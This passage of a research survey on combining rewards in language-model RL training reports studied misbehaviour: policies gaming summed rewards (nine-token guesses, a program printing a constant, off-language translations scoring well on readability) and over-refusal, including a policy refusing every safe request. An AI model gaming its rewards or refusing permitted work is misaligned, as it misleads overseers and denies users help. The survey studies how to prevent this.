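and the easy approach leads by $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$. This is positive whenever both probabilities are below 1. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the sums are 1.10 and 1.01. The easy approach is correct 10% of the time and the hard one 91%, so maximizing the sum gains 0.09 points of reward and gives up 81 percentage points of accuracy.

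Li and colleagues proved that a policy trained with GRPO ends up using the easy approach under any symmetric rule for combining the two rewards, where symmetric means that the total stays the same if the rewards swap values. The rule must also give more for one reward than for none, and never less for both than for one. The proof covers every starting policy, but it assumes average updates without sampling noise and training that never stops. In one calculation, the policy started by using the hard approach 45% of the time and the easy one 5%. The hard approach became more common at first, and the easy one reached 99% only after about 10,000 updates.

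Much of the conclusion follows directly from the model's assumptions. The easy approach has the higher expected sum, so any optimizer that succeeds in maximizing the sum will choose it. The theorem also shows that neither GRPO's normalization nor a favorable starting point prevents this. The result depends on the hard approach being brief only as often as the easy approach is correct. If the hard approach were brief 20% of the time instead of 10%, with the same accuracy, its expected sum would be 1.11, higher than the easy approach's.

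Whether this outcome counts as hacking depends on what the developer wants. If only the primary reward matters, it is hacking whenever $\rho > 0$, since the hard approach is then correct more often. If the developer values both rewards, giving the primary a weight of $w_P$ and the secondary a smaller weight of $w_A$, the hard approach is better by $(1-\eta)(\rho w_P - w_A)$, so the result is hacking only if $\rho w_P > w_A$. With $\rho = 0.9$, it is hacking if the secondary goal is less than 90% as important as the primary one. But if the problem is so hard that $\rho = 0.3$, a developer who considers correctness twice as important as brevity should accept the short guess, because $0.3 \times 2$ is less than 1.

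### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is a gate, which pays the secondary reward only if the response has earned the primary one:

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}.$$

Here $R_P$ and $R_A$ are the primary and secondary rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. In the example above, the easy approach now averages 0.10 and the hard one about 0.51. In the same simplified setting, they proved that GRPO converges to the hard approach for any positive $\lambda$, as long as $\rho > 0$ and $\eta < 1$.

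The gate was tested by training Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems, with a secondary reward for answers under 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

| Reward | Pass@4 | Average tokens | Share both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Correctness plus brevity | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
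| Brevity gated on correctness | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

Training on the plain sum produced a policy that gave a bare guess of about nine tokens. It still outscored the starting model, whose responses averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so they were often cut off. As in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the guessing policy scored higher on the plain sum (1.21) than the more accurate gated policy (1.14).

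The failure is clearer in programming, where training on the sum lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 from its starting level of 0.459 to 0.350, while the gate raised it to 0.595. The secondary reward was for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. In one example, a smaller Qwen model trained on the sum wrote a program that printed a constant without reading its input.

The damage was smaller in a larger model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a 512-token threshold for brevity, ended with 58% of its answers correct under the sum, 66% with the gate and 71% when trained on correctness alone. Even with the gate, shorter reasoning made two Llama models less accurate. They answered 77% of problems correctly when trained on correctness alone, but only 66% and 63% with gated brevity.

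Someone has to decide which reward is primary. Li and colleagues suggest training a separate copy of the policy on each reward for 300 steps and choosing the reward that moves its copy least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that shortcuts tend to be responses the starting model almost never gives. In every main comparison, this test selected correctness, and the secondary reward moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far. They acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee a good reward, and that the method doesn't handle several equally important goals, which are common in human judgments. In the coffee-machine example, a gate on accuracy could mean that Answer B got no credit for completeness until its dose was right. But the judge gave B's accuracy 3 out of 5, so the developer would also have to choose a passing score.

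With $\lambda = 1$, the gated reward is half the sum of the correctness reward and a brevity reward that counts only for correct answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had tested that combination earlier in the year in *GDPO*, with weaker results. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the starting model was right 55.4% of the time, and training with GRPO on the plain sum lowered this to 50.2%. Gating raised it to 53.3%, but the share of responses over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. On the other four tests, accuracy fell by about a point on three and stayed the same on one. The plain sum had reduced accuracy only a little under this looser limit, so gating had less to recover.

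### Why a smaller weight may not be enough

With GRPO, lowering the weight on the secondary reward often fails, though it seems simpler than gating it. This is because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which can cancel the weight, just as it can cancel the size of a reward for abstaining. If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short, the short ones have an advantage of about 1.73 and the long ones about −0.58, whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.001. The weight has an effect only in groups where at least one response is correct.

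Hard problems therefore still push the policy toward shorter answers at full strength. If its answers become too short to solve other problems, more groups will contain no correct response, and the weight will matter even less. Gating avoids this because all eight responses in such a group would earn 0, so the group would not affect training.

Li and colleagues varied the weight in a harsher test, where the secondary reward imitated a faulty grader by giving credit for any negative final answer. About 5% of the problems had a negative solution. With Qwen3-1.7B, they tried secondary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but by the end of every run nearly all answers were negative and only 2–3% were correct, compared with 31% for the gate. A weight of 0.1 protected the larger Qwen3-4B in this test, but not when the secondary reward was for brevity, where pass@4 ended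 at 0.213. A weight that is safe for one reward may therefore not be safe for another.

Changing the weights on separate scores also had a limited effect in other experiments. Yuan and colleagues weighted accuracy twice as heavily as format or length, which raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy only from 37.5% to 45.9%. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong responses barely changed, and it rose clearly only at 0.25.

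This weakness comes from the normalization, so it doesn't affect every weighted sum. In the two-reward model, an algorithm that doesn't divide by the spread chooses the hard approach whenever the secondary weight is less than $\rho$ times the primary weight. This condition is difficult to guarantee across a whole dataset, since a problem with $\rho = 0.05$ needs a secondary weight below one-twentieth of the primary weight. Li and colleagues tested such an algorithm only with equal weights, and its accuracy collapsed too.

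### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu and colleagues point out that with two yes-or-no rewards and two responses, GRPO treats totals of 0 and 1 the same as totals of 0 and 2, although the second pair differs on both criteria. Their method, GDPO, instead normalizes each reward within the group before adding them, as Umer and colleagues did with their three learned dimensions. GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed the same calculation without the final rescaling.

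When rewards measured on different scales are added together, one can dominate training. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, GRPO's advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

Separate normalization also changes how much a rare success counts. Suppose one of eight responses is correct but long, six are wrong but short, and one is wrong and long.

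| Response | Number | Advantage when summed first | Advantage when normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Wrong, short | 6 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, long | 1 | −2.65 | −2.11 |

Summing first gives a correct long answer and a short wrong one the same advantage. Normalizing first favors the correct answer, but only because correct answers are rarer in this group. If the group had six correct long answers, one short wrong answer and one long wrong answer, normalizing first would favor the short wrong answer, with an advantage of 0.91. If the long wrong answer were then replaced by a second short wrong one, every advantage would be zero. The method therefore corrects for the scale and rarity of each reward, but not for its importance.

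Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese with two rewards, one for similarity to a reference translation and one for readability. After training with GRPO, 68.7% of its outputs weren't in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training, because the readability measure gave high scores to simple text in other languages. With MO-GRPO, the figure was 5.6%. GPT-4o mini preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations to the starting model's in 71.7% of cases, and preferred the GRPO model's to the starting model's in 33.2%.

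But the readability reward was faulty, and fixing it removed most of the difference. Once the researchers penalized output in the wrong language, GRPO's win rate rose to 71.5%, against 74.0% for MO-GRPO. In their English-to-Japanese experiments, putting the two rewards on a common scale before training also prevented the hacking, which suggests that the main problem was the rewards' different scales.

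Liu and colleagues report smaller gains for GDPO. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, its accuracy over five runs averaged 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its output was also correctly formatted slightly more often with GDPO. The table shows accuracy on AIME after training for correctness and length.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
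| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO on all three models but still lost some. For the smallest model, both methods reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model got its best AIME result, 57.7%, with GDPO and the gated length reward combined.

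Yuan and colleagues tested GDPO on their own task and also found a benefit. With the same fixed weights, accuracy was 52.5% under GDPO and 37.5% under GRPO. The sum of the three scores barely reflects this difference, at 2.25 under GDPO and 2.26 under GRPO.

Li and colleagues' results are much less favorable. In their brevity test with Qwen3-4B, MO-GRPO fell to a pass@4 of 0.217, no better than ordinary GRPO. Their convergence theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because MO-GRPO's advantage depends on which reward a response earned as well as on the total. But in numerical calculations with $\rho = 0.9$ and groups of eight, MO-GRPO also settled on the easy approach when $\eta$ was below 0.18. Above that value, the outcome depended on the starting policy.

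The difference in task probably explains much of this disagreement. A 200-token limit rules out most full solutions, while limits of 2,800 or 4,000 tokens leave room for many of them. Before training, only about 1% of Qwen3-4B's answers were under 200 tokens and 5% were correct, so separate normalization would at first have amplified the reward for brevity more than the reward for correctness. Despite these doubts, developers have begun to use GDPO elsewhere. *APE* (2026), which describes a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, uses GDPO instead of GRPO when training involves several rewards.

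### Scores learned from human preferences

The language-model test closest to human judgment showed no collapse. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on open-ended requests, using ArmoRM to score helpfulness, correctness and coherence. With fixed equal weights, average helpfulness rose from 55.1 to 78.5, correctness from 55.3 to 77.2 and coherence from 63.4 to 81.0. With adaptive weights, the three scores averaged 79.5, only slightly above the 78.9 reached with equal weights. They note that the scores are highly correlated, which leaves little room to raise one by lowering another. However, ArmoRM supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so the experiment couldn't have detected a fault common to all three.

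Ichihara and colleagues combined a learned preference score with a rule that rewarded matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised a Qwen model's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider MO-GRPO's result the right outcome for conflicting rewards, but it could equally mean that the rewards canceled out and the policy learned very little. They had no separate measure of quality to settle the question.

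More direct evidence comes from image generation. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on an equally weighted sum of scores from four reward models. Two of them, HP and ICT, predicted people's choices between images about 88% of the time, while HPS and CLIP were right 73% and 60% of the time. Compared with the original model's images, the trained model's images mainly improved on HPS, one of the less reliable scores. The HPS score was higher for the new image on 83% of prompts, but the scores from the two better predictors were higher on only 51% and 52%. All four scores improved together on just 12.7% of prompts.

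Their alternative generates 50 images for each prompt and keeps those on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other image is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Training then moves the scores of new images toward the scores of that set. A vision-language model checks for early signs of hacking and removes any reward model that seems to be causing it. HP and ICT remained after this step. With this method, all four scores improved for 17.1% of prompts.

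Ten people then compared images from the new method with those from other models. They preferred the new method's images 79.6% of the time against a model trained on a weighted sum of all four rewards, 76.3% against the original model and 61.3% against a model trained on HP alone. The weighted sum therefore did no better against the new method than the original model did, and HP alone did considerably better than either. These comparisons are indirect, but they suggest that adding weak scores to a strong one can remove much of its benefit.

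Ba and colleagues attribute hacking to weak reward models and to using one target score for all prompts, even though the best achievable score varies between prompts. Their evidence is stronger for the first cause. In the loss they criticize, the common target is a constant, so changing it wouldn't affect training. Giving each prompt its own target while still summing the four rewards barely helped. All four scores improved for 13.7% of prompts, compared with 13.4% for the best ordinary sum. The full method changed the targets, the way of combining scores and the set of reward models, so its success can't be credited to avoiding addition alone. Li and colleagues adapted frontier targets to their brevity test but left out the step that removes weak rewards, and Qwen3-4B again collapsed to nine-token guesses.

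## Helpfulness against harmlessness: one combined signal or two

Developers can usually say whether correctness or brevity matters more, but helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to rank, because a model that answers everything will sometimes help someone do harm, while refusing everything would make it useless. When safety training makes a model less helpful, the loss may be necessary for safety or it may be one that better training would have avoided, and only an avoidable loss counts against a combined signal.

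### Separate labels, one reward model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the comparisons for HH-RLHF. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

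The labels therefore kept the two criteria apart, and the reward model combined them by learning from both sets. The sets conflicted enough that a reward model trained on only one ranked pairs from the other much worse than chance. One trained on a mixture did well on both, especially if it was large. Raising the weight on harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. A large reward model can apparently learn which requests deserve an answer, so combining the criteria at this stage need not reduce accuracy much.

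The policies still became evasive. Early in the project, many gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. A policy could score well on harmlessness just by recognizing harmful requests and declining them, which is much easier to learn than being helpful. Song proposes a similar mechanism, in which a unified reward favors whichever goal is easiest to optimize.

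However, the labels themselves contained little guidance on how to handle a harmful request well, because workers chose the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from there. The researchers wanted a model that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the person out of the plan, which they called "hostage negotiation". A separate harmlessness score trained on the same labels would probably have been highest for "I can't answer that" too. The researchers partly fixed the problem by including more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that future workers choose the best reply instead of the worst.

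### Moving along the curve or falling inside it

With two goals, the Pareto frontier of policies is a curve. A policy lies inside the curve if another policy does at least as well on both goals and better on at least one.

Suppose policy A scores 80 on helpfulness and 70 on harmlessness, policy B scores 60 and 90, and policy C scores 60 and 70. The choice between A and B depends on how much a developer values each goal. Using C is a waste, because A is more helpful and just as harmless. Neither A nor B dominates a policy D that scores 65 and 75, but a developer who sent each request to A or B at random, with equal probability, would average 70 and 80, which is better on both goals. Waste can therefore go unnoticed when researchers compare policies only in pairs. Nobody can observe the best attainable curve directly, so researchers have to produce something better than a policy to show that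 it lies inside the curve.

Adding more helpfulness prompts mainly moves a policy along its trade-off curve between helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's next project gave better evidence that the original policies fell short of the best achievable trade-off. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model produce all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, applying one of 16 written principles to each, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. They mixed these labels with 135,296 human ones, fitted a single reward model and trained the policy on its score. At a given level of helpfulness, the new policies were less harmful than those trained on human labels for both goals, and they were almost never evasive.

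Much of the evasiveness was therefore avoidable, and removing it didn't take a second signal. The comparison did give the new method two advantages. Its policies began from a model already fine-tuned on corrected versions of harmful answers, while the older method's began from a plain pretrained model. The evaluators were also told to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, while the workers who produced the older labels had no such instruction. But this second difference supports the researchers' own diagnosis that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. The new method could also be over-optimized. After too much training, its policies became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

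### Safe RLHF: a reward, a cost and an adjustable weight

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) kept the two criteria separate for longer. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation, and as unsafe otherwise. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

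The researchers fitted an ordinary reward model $R$ to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ to the harmlessness rankings, with higher costs for more harmful responses. An extra term in the cost model's loss used safe-or-unsafe labels to push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Ordinary reward scores have no natural zero, so without these labels a requirement to keep the cost below zero would be meaningless.

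Training then maximizes average reward subject to a limit on average cost:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where $d$ sets how far below zero the average cost must be. To enforce the limit, the researchers trained the policy on $R - \lambda C$, divided by $1+\lambda$ to keep the updates a similar size. The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training:

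$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big).$$

The weight on safety relative to helpfulness, $\lambda$, rises when responses are too harmful on average and falls when they are safe enough. In the first round, $\lambda$ started at 1 with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $d = 0$, so an average cost of 5 would have raised $\lambda$ by about 5% in one update.

At any moment, the policy still trains on one weighted sum. In theory, if a KL penalty applies and the policy can assign any probability to any response, the best policy under the safety limit is also the best policy for one particular fixed $\lambda$. Adjusting the multiplier is a way to find that weight from a safety limit, which developers may find easier to choose than the weight itself.

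The limit applies only to the average cost. Nine responses at −2 and one at +10 average −0.8, which would pass a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods with stricter conditions, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs.

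Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model with no preference training, and trained it for three rounds, collecting new labels in each. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. In human evaluations, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means evaluators would choose the final model over the original about 89% and 80% of the time. The starting model was clearly far inside the trade-off curve, but almost any competent preference training might have improved it on both goals.

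In one comparison from the first round, workers gave a single overall preference for the same responses, and the researchers trained an ordinary reward model and a PPO policy on those labels. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Workers agreed with one another 61.7% of the time on overall preference, compared with 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. The resulting policy might have made a worse trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or it might just have favoured helpfulness more on the same trade-off curve. Developers can't easily find out which, because a single label gives them no weight between the two goals to adjust afterwards. Safe RLHF also had safe-or-unsafe labels, which the baseline lacked.

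The other comparison kept the reward and cost models but replaced the changing multiplier with a fixed weight. The researchers tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights improved one goal at the other's expense. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still rated the results below Safe RLHF. This is better evidence of waste, because the labels were the same and the researchers tried a range of weights. However, they tested nothing between 2 and 5, and a better fixed weight might have closed the gap. The result supports adjusting the weight during training, but it isn't evidence against adding the two scores.

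### Rules added to a helpfulness score

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained a baseline with one reward model for both helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's annotators, who had months of practice with the safety policy, rated four responses to each safety-related prompt from 1 to 7. These ratings made up about 1% of the reward model's training data, and the rest came from a helpfulness dataset. The policy trained with this reward model refused every safe request in the evaluation set.

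The cause was that only a third of the safe prompts came with an example of a bad refusal. The data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers added bad refusals for every safe prompt and retrained the baseline. Without this fix, their method would have looked far better by comparison, and a reader might have blamed the combined reward for a problem caused by missing examples.

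Their method turns a safety policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, for example that it apologizes, criticizes the user or complies with the request. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The researchers chose the weights $w_i$ so that the total would rank synthetic responses in the intended order. For a request that calls for refusal, a short polite refusal should score above a judgmental one, and both should score above compliance. The policy still trains on a single sum, but the rules reach it directly instead of through a reward model's imitation of human ratings.

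Researchers on the team, who knew the policy well but not which model had written which response, judged the results.

| Safety training | Responses free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

No policy beats another on both measures. The researchers combine the two into an F1 score, on which the rules policy gets 97.1 and the human-label policy 91.7, but a developer who cared mainly about preventing unsafe answers might still choose the human-label policy. A fairer test compares the rules policy with a random mixture of the other two. Sending 57% of requests to the human-label policy and the rest to the helpfulness-only policy would match the rules policy in keeping 97.3% of responses free of disallowed content. The mixture would answer only about 90.5%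 of safe requests, 6.5 points fewer than the rules policy, so some of the human-label policy's refusals were avoidable.

Mu and colleagues also added the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels. In a medium-sized model, the share of safe requests it answered rose by 16 points, and safety fell by about 3. Changing the ratio of prompts that call for refusal to prompts that call for an answer improved one measure and worsened the other, as one would expect from movement along a trade-off curve.

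### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Until 2025, OpenAI trained its models to either answer a request in full or refuse it, depending heavily on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technically worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic composition, then refused a blunter request for the same information.

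Their alternative judges the response instead of the request. One reward model scores safety, $s$, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance with it. Another scores helpfulness, $h$, also from 0 to 1, and gives credit for explaining a refusal or offering safe alternatives as well as for doing what the user asked. The reward is the product,

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Multiplying the two scores works like a graded version of the gate that Li and colleagues used for brevity. Adding detail to a completely unsafe answer doesn't raise the reward, as it would under a sum. A safe reply that offers general guidance ($h = 0.6$, $s = 1$) gets a reward of 0.6, and a bare refusal ($h = 0.1$, $s = 1$) gets 0.1. But the product doesn't set a strict limit on safety violations. A full answer that is a borderline violation ($h = 1$, $s = 0.5$) gets 0.5, more than the 0.4 for a completely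 safe answer with $h = 0.4$.

The researchers trained two otherwise similar models, one with the older refusal method and one with safe-completions. Outside reviewers, who applied their own judgment instead of OpenAI's policy, compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completions model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's, and found the safe-completions model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. In automated grading of responses to about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, safety improved where the user's intent was unclear and stayed about the same elsewhere.

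In the same grading, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain follows from the definition of helpfulness, because a bare refusal gets the lowest score and the new training rewards higher-scoring alternatives. The averages also include only responses the grader had marked safe. The human comparison is more convincing because reviewers could decide for themselves what counted as helpful.

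The new method made the model more helpful with no loss of safety, so a better trade-off was available than the one the refusal-trained model had reached. Refusal training was a serious baseline, since OpenAI had used it for o3, and both models had the same amount of safety training. The most likely explanation is that a choice between answering and refusing leaves out useful partial answers. That makes the result one of the better arguments against coarse supervision, but not an argument against scalar rewards, because the new method multiplies its two scores into a single number. The new method also changed the example answers used before reinforcement learning, and the researchers didn't test a sum of the same two scores, so the benefit of multiplying them is unknown.

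Yuan and colleagues found similar improvements when they compared GPT-5 with o3, but those models differ in many other ways. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a growing body of work has also moved from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives.

### Comparing whole curves

A study that reports one policy per method can easily mistake a different balance for a better method. Tracing each method's curve avoids this, but training a new policy for every balance is expensive. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, found a cheaper way. They trained one policy per reward, all from the same starting model, and averaged the policies' parameters:

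$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share given to the second policy, so a developer can choose the balance after training by changing $\lambda$. The averaged policies scored above the straight line that random mixing would give. A network made by averaging the parameters of two others could easily have performed badly, but averaging worked here because the two policies had stayed close to their common starting point.

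For comparison, the researchers trained LLaMA-7B on weighted sums of the same two rewards, repeating the training with different weights. In the summarization tests, one reward favored completeness and the other factual accuracy. The researchers measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, so lower scores were better. Parameter averaging scored 0.367 on news articles, against 0.340 for the weighted sums, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 1.186. Training across a range of weights therefore produced nearly the same curve as averaging policies never trained on a combined reward, so adding the rewards lost little or nothing in these tests. However, none of the main language experiments included a harmlessness reward, so applying this result to safety training is an inference.

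Training on a single criterion can also fall short of the curve. In an image-generation experiment, Rame and colleagues trained one model on each of two measures of visual appeal. Giving the second model a 10% or 20% share in the average improved the scores on both measures. They also note that the true frontier is unknown, since better data or a better algorithm could move it, so a fair comparison must hold the rest of the training constant.

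Newer methods aim to cover the curve with less training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a single policy that takes the desired balance in its prompt and produces a curve comparable to that from training separately on each weighting. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) varied the weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor using Anthropic's data. Its curves lay outside those of two rival methods, which often lost performance sharply when humor and harmlessness conflicted. The rivals therefore lost more performance than the trade-off required, but they were also multi-objective methods, so the result can't show how much is lost by using one signal.

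The best method can depend on how the goals are weighted. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a method that balances goals as the model generates text, without retraining it. Its trade-off curve for helpfulness and harmlessness extended further than those of the methods it was compared with. But when helpfulness had no weight and harmlessness was balanced only against humor, GenARM, one of those methods, reached the highest harmlessness scores.

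A single point for each policy can still reveal an avoidable loss if one policy does better than another on one measure and no worse on the other. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports a policy with a harmlessness rate of 96.5% and a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%, while two rivals had safety scores above 94% but helpfulness win rates of no more than 71%. The paper describes the rivals' result as a severe alignment tax. These figures don't show how much of the helpfulness gap would have closed if the rivals had weighted the two objectives differently.

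The real conflict that remains between the two goals is harder to measure. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the labeling scheme behind Safe RLHF, found no significant correlation between a response's helpfulness score and its safety label. *EvoPref* (2026), which searches for policies with different balances, reports a correlation of −0.67 between helpfulness and harmlessness. These findings are compatible because individual responses can be good or bad on both counts, while policies already near the frontier can gain on one goal only by losing something on the other. Even a strong negative correlation doesn't show how large that loss is.

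The pyrotechnics question shows a trade-off that no reward design can remove. GPT-5 declined to give the firing-circuit values and suggested professional standards and manufacturers' data instead. That reply is safer if the user means harm, but less useful if the user is a licensed technician who sent the same words.

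## Abilities lost in alignment training: measurements and their causes

Alignment training often makes models worse at tasks it isn't meant to change, such as translating French or solving word problems. This forgetting differs from the loss of accuracy under summed rewards, where correctness was itself one of the competing rewards. Annotators who compare chat responses usually don't judge translation. If coarse labels cause forgetting, more detailed judgments of those responses should protect abilities the annotators didn't judge. That could happen indirectly, for example if better labels let a model learn the same preferences with less training.

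### Early losses and their repair

InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension, translation and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. To reduce these losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in next-word training, which didn't make labelers like the responses any less. The model could therefore satisfy the same coarse labels and keep much more of its ability.

Model size also affects whether alignment training reduces ability. In their 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues reported that RLHF made small models worse on many standard tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests that included no worked examples. All the models learned from the same kind of comparison, so the labels alone can't explain why some lost ability and others gained it.

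Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked what a model forgot during training. They first taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions. Then they repeatedly sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

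They compared several remedies, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the model's parameters and training only a small set of added parameters. These reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. The best compromise came from averaging the weights of the models from before and after RLHF. Rame and colleagues used the same operation to blend policies trained on different rewards.

On two of three benchmarks, averaging also did better than replaying pretraining text, even with up to four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues suggest that replay did worse because it covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

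Averaging the network's weights from before and after alignment training, in the lower layers only, improved both the reward and the test scores, so some of the forgetting had brought no gain in reward. Lin and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which chat and the older tasks share features in those layers, and the two versions of the network complement each other.

None of these remedies changed the labels, so developers can reduce forgetting without finer judgments. The labels might still have contributed to the forgetting, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause.

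### Which preference pairs do the damage

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, kept the type of label the same and asked which pairs cause forgetting. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, then tested its general knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, programming and mathematics. The mathematics test was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

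| Training pairs | Average ability | GSM8K | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.9 | 84.9 | 61.6 |
| All 43,835 | 71.5 | 76.3 | 65.4 |
| Random 5% | 74.8 | 83.2 | 64.8 |
| 5% selected by PD | 72.7 | 79.8 | 66.3 |
| 5% selected by BALIGN | 76.0 | 85.6 | 66.3 |

Training on all the pairs hurt instruction following most, lowering it from 80.6 to 70.7. Training on a random 5% of them produced 84% of the gain in preference accuracy but only 39% of the forgetting.

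The researchers trace the damage to the DPO gradient. DPO widens a margin $m$, which is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response minus how much it has raised that of the rejected one. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so length affects the margin directly. Let $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ be the average change per token in the preferred and rejected responses, and $\bar r$ the mean of the two. If $\bar\ell$ is the mean length of the responses and $\Delta\ell$ is the preferred response's length minus the other's, then

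$$m = \bar r\,\Delta\ell + (\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar\ell.$$

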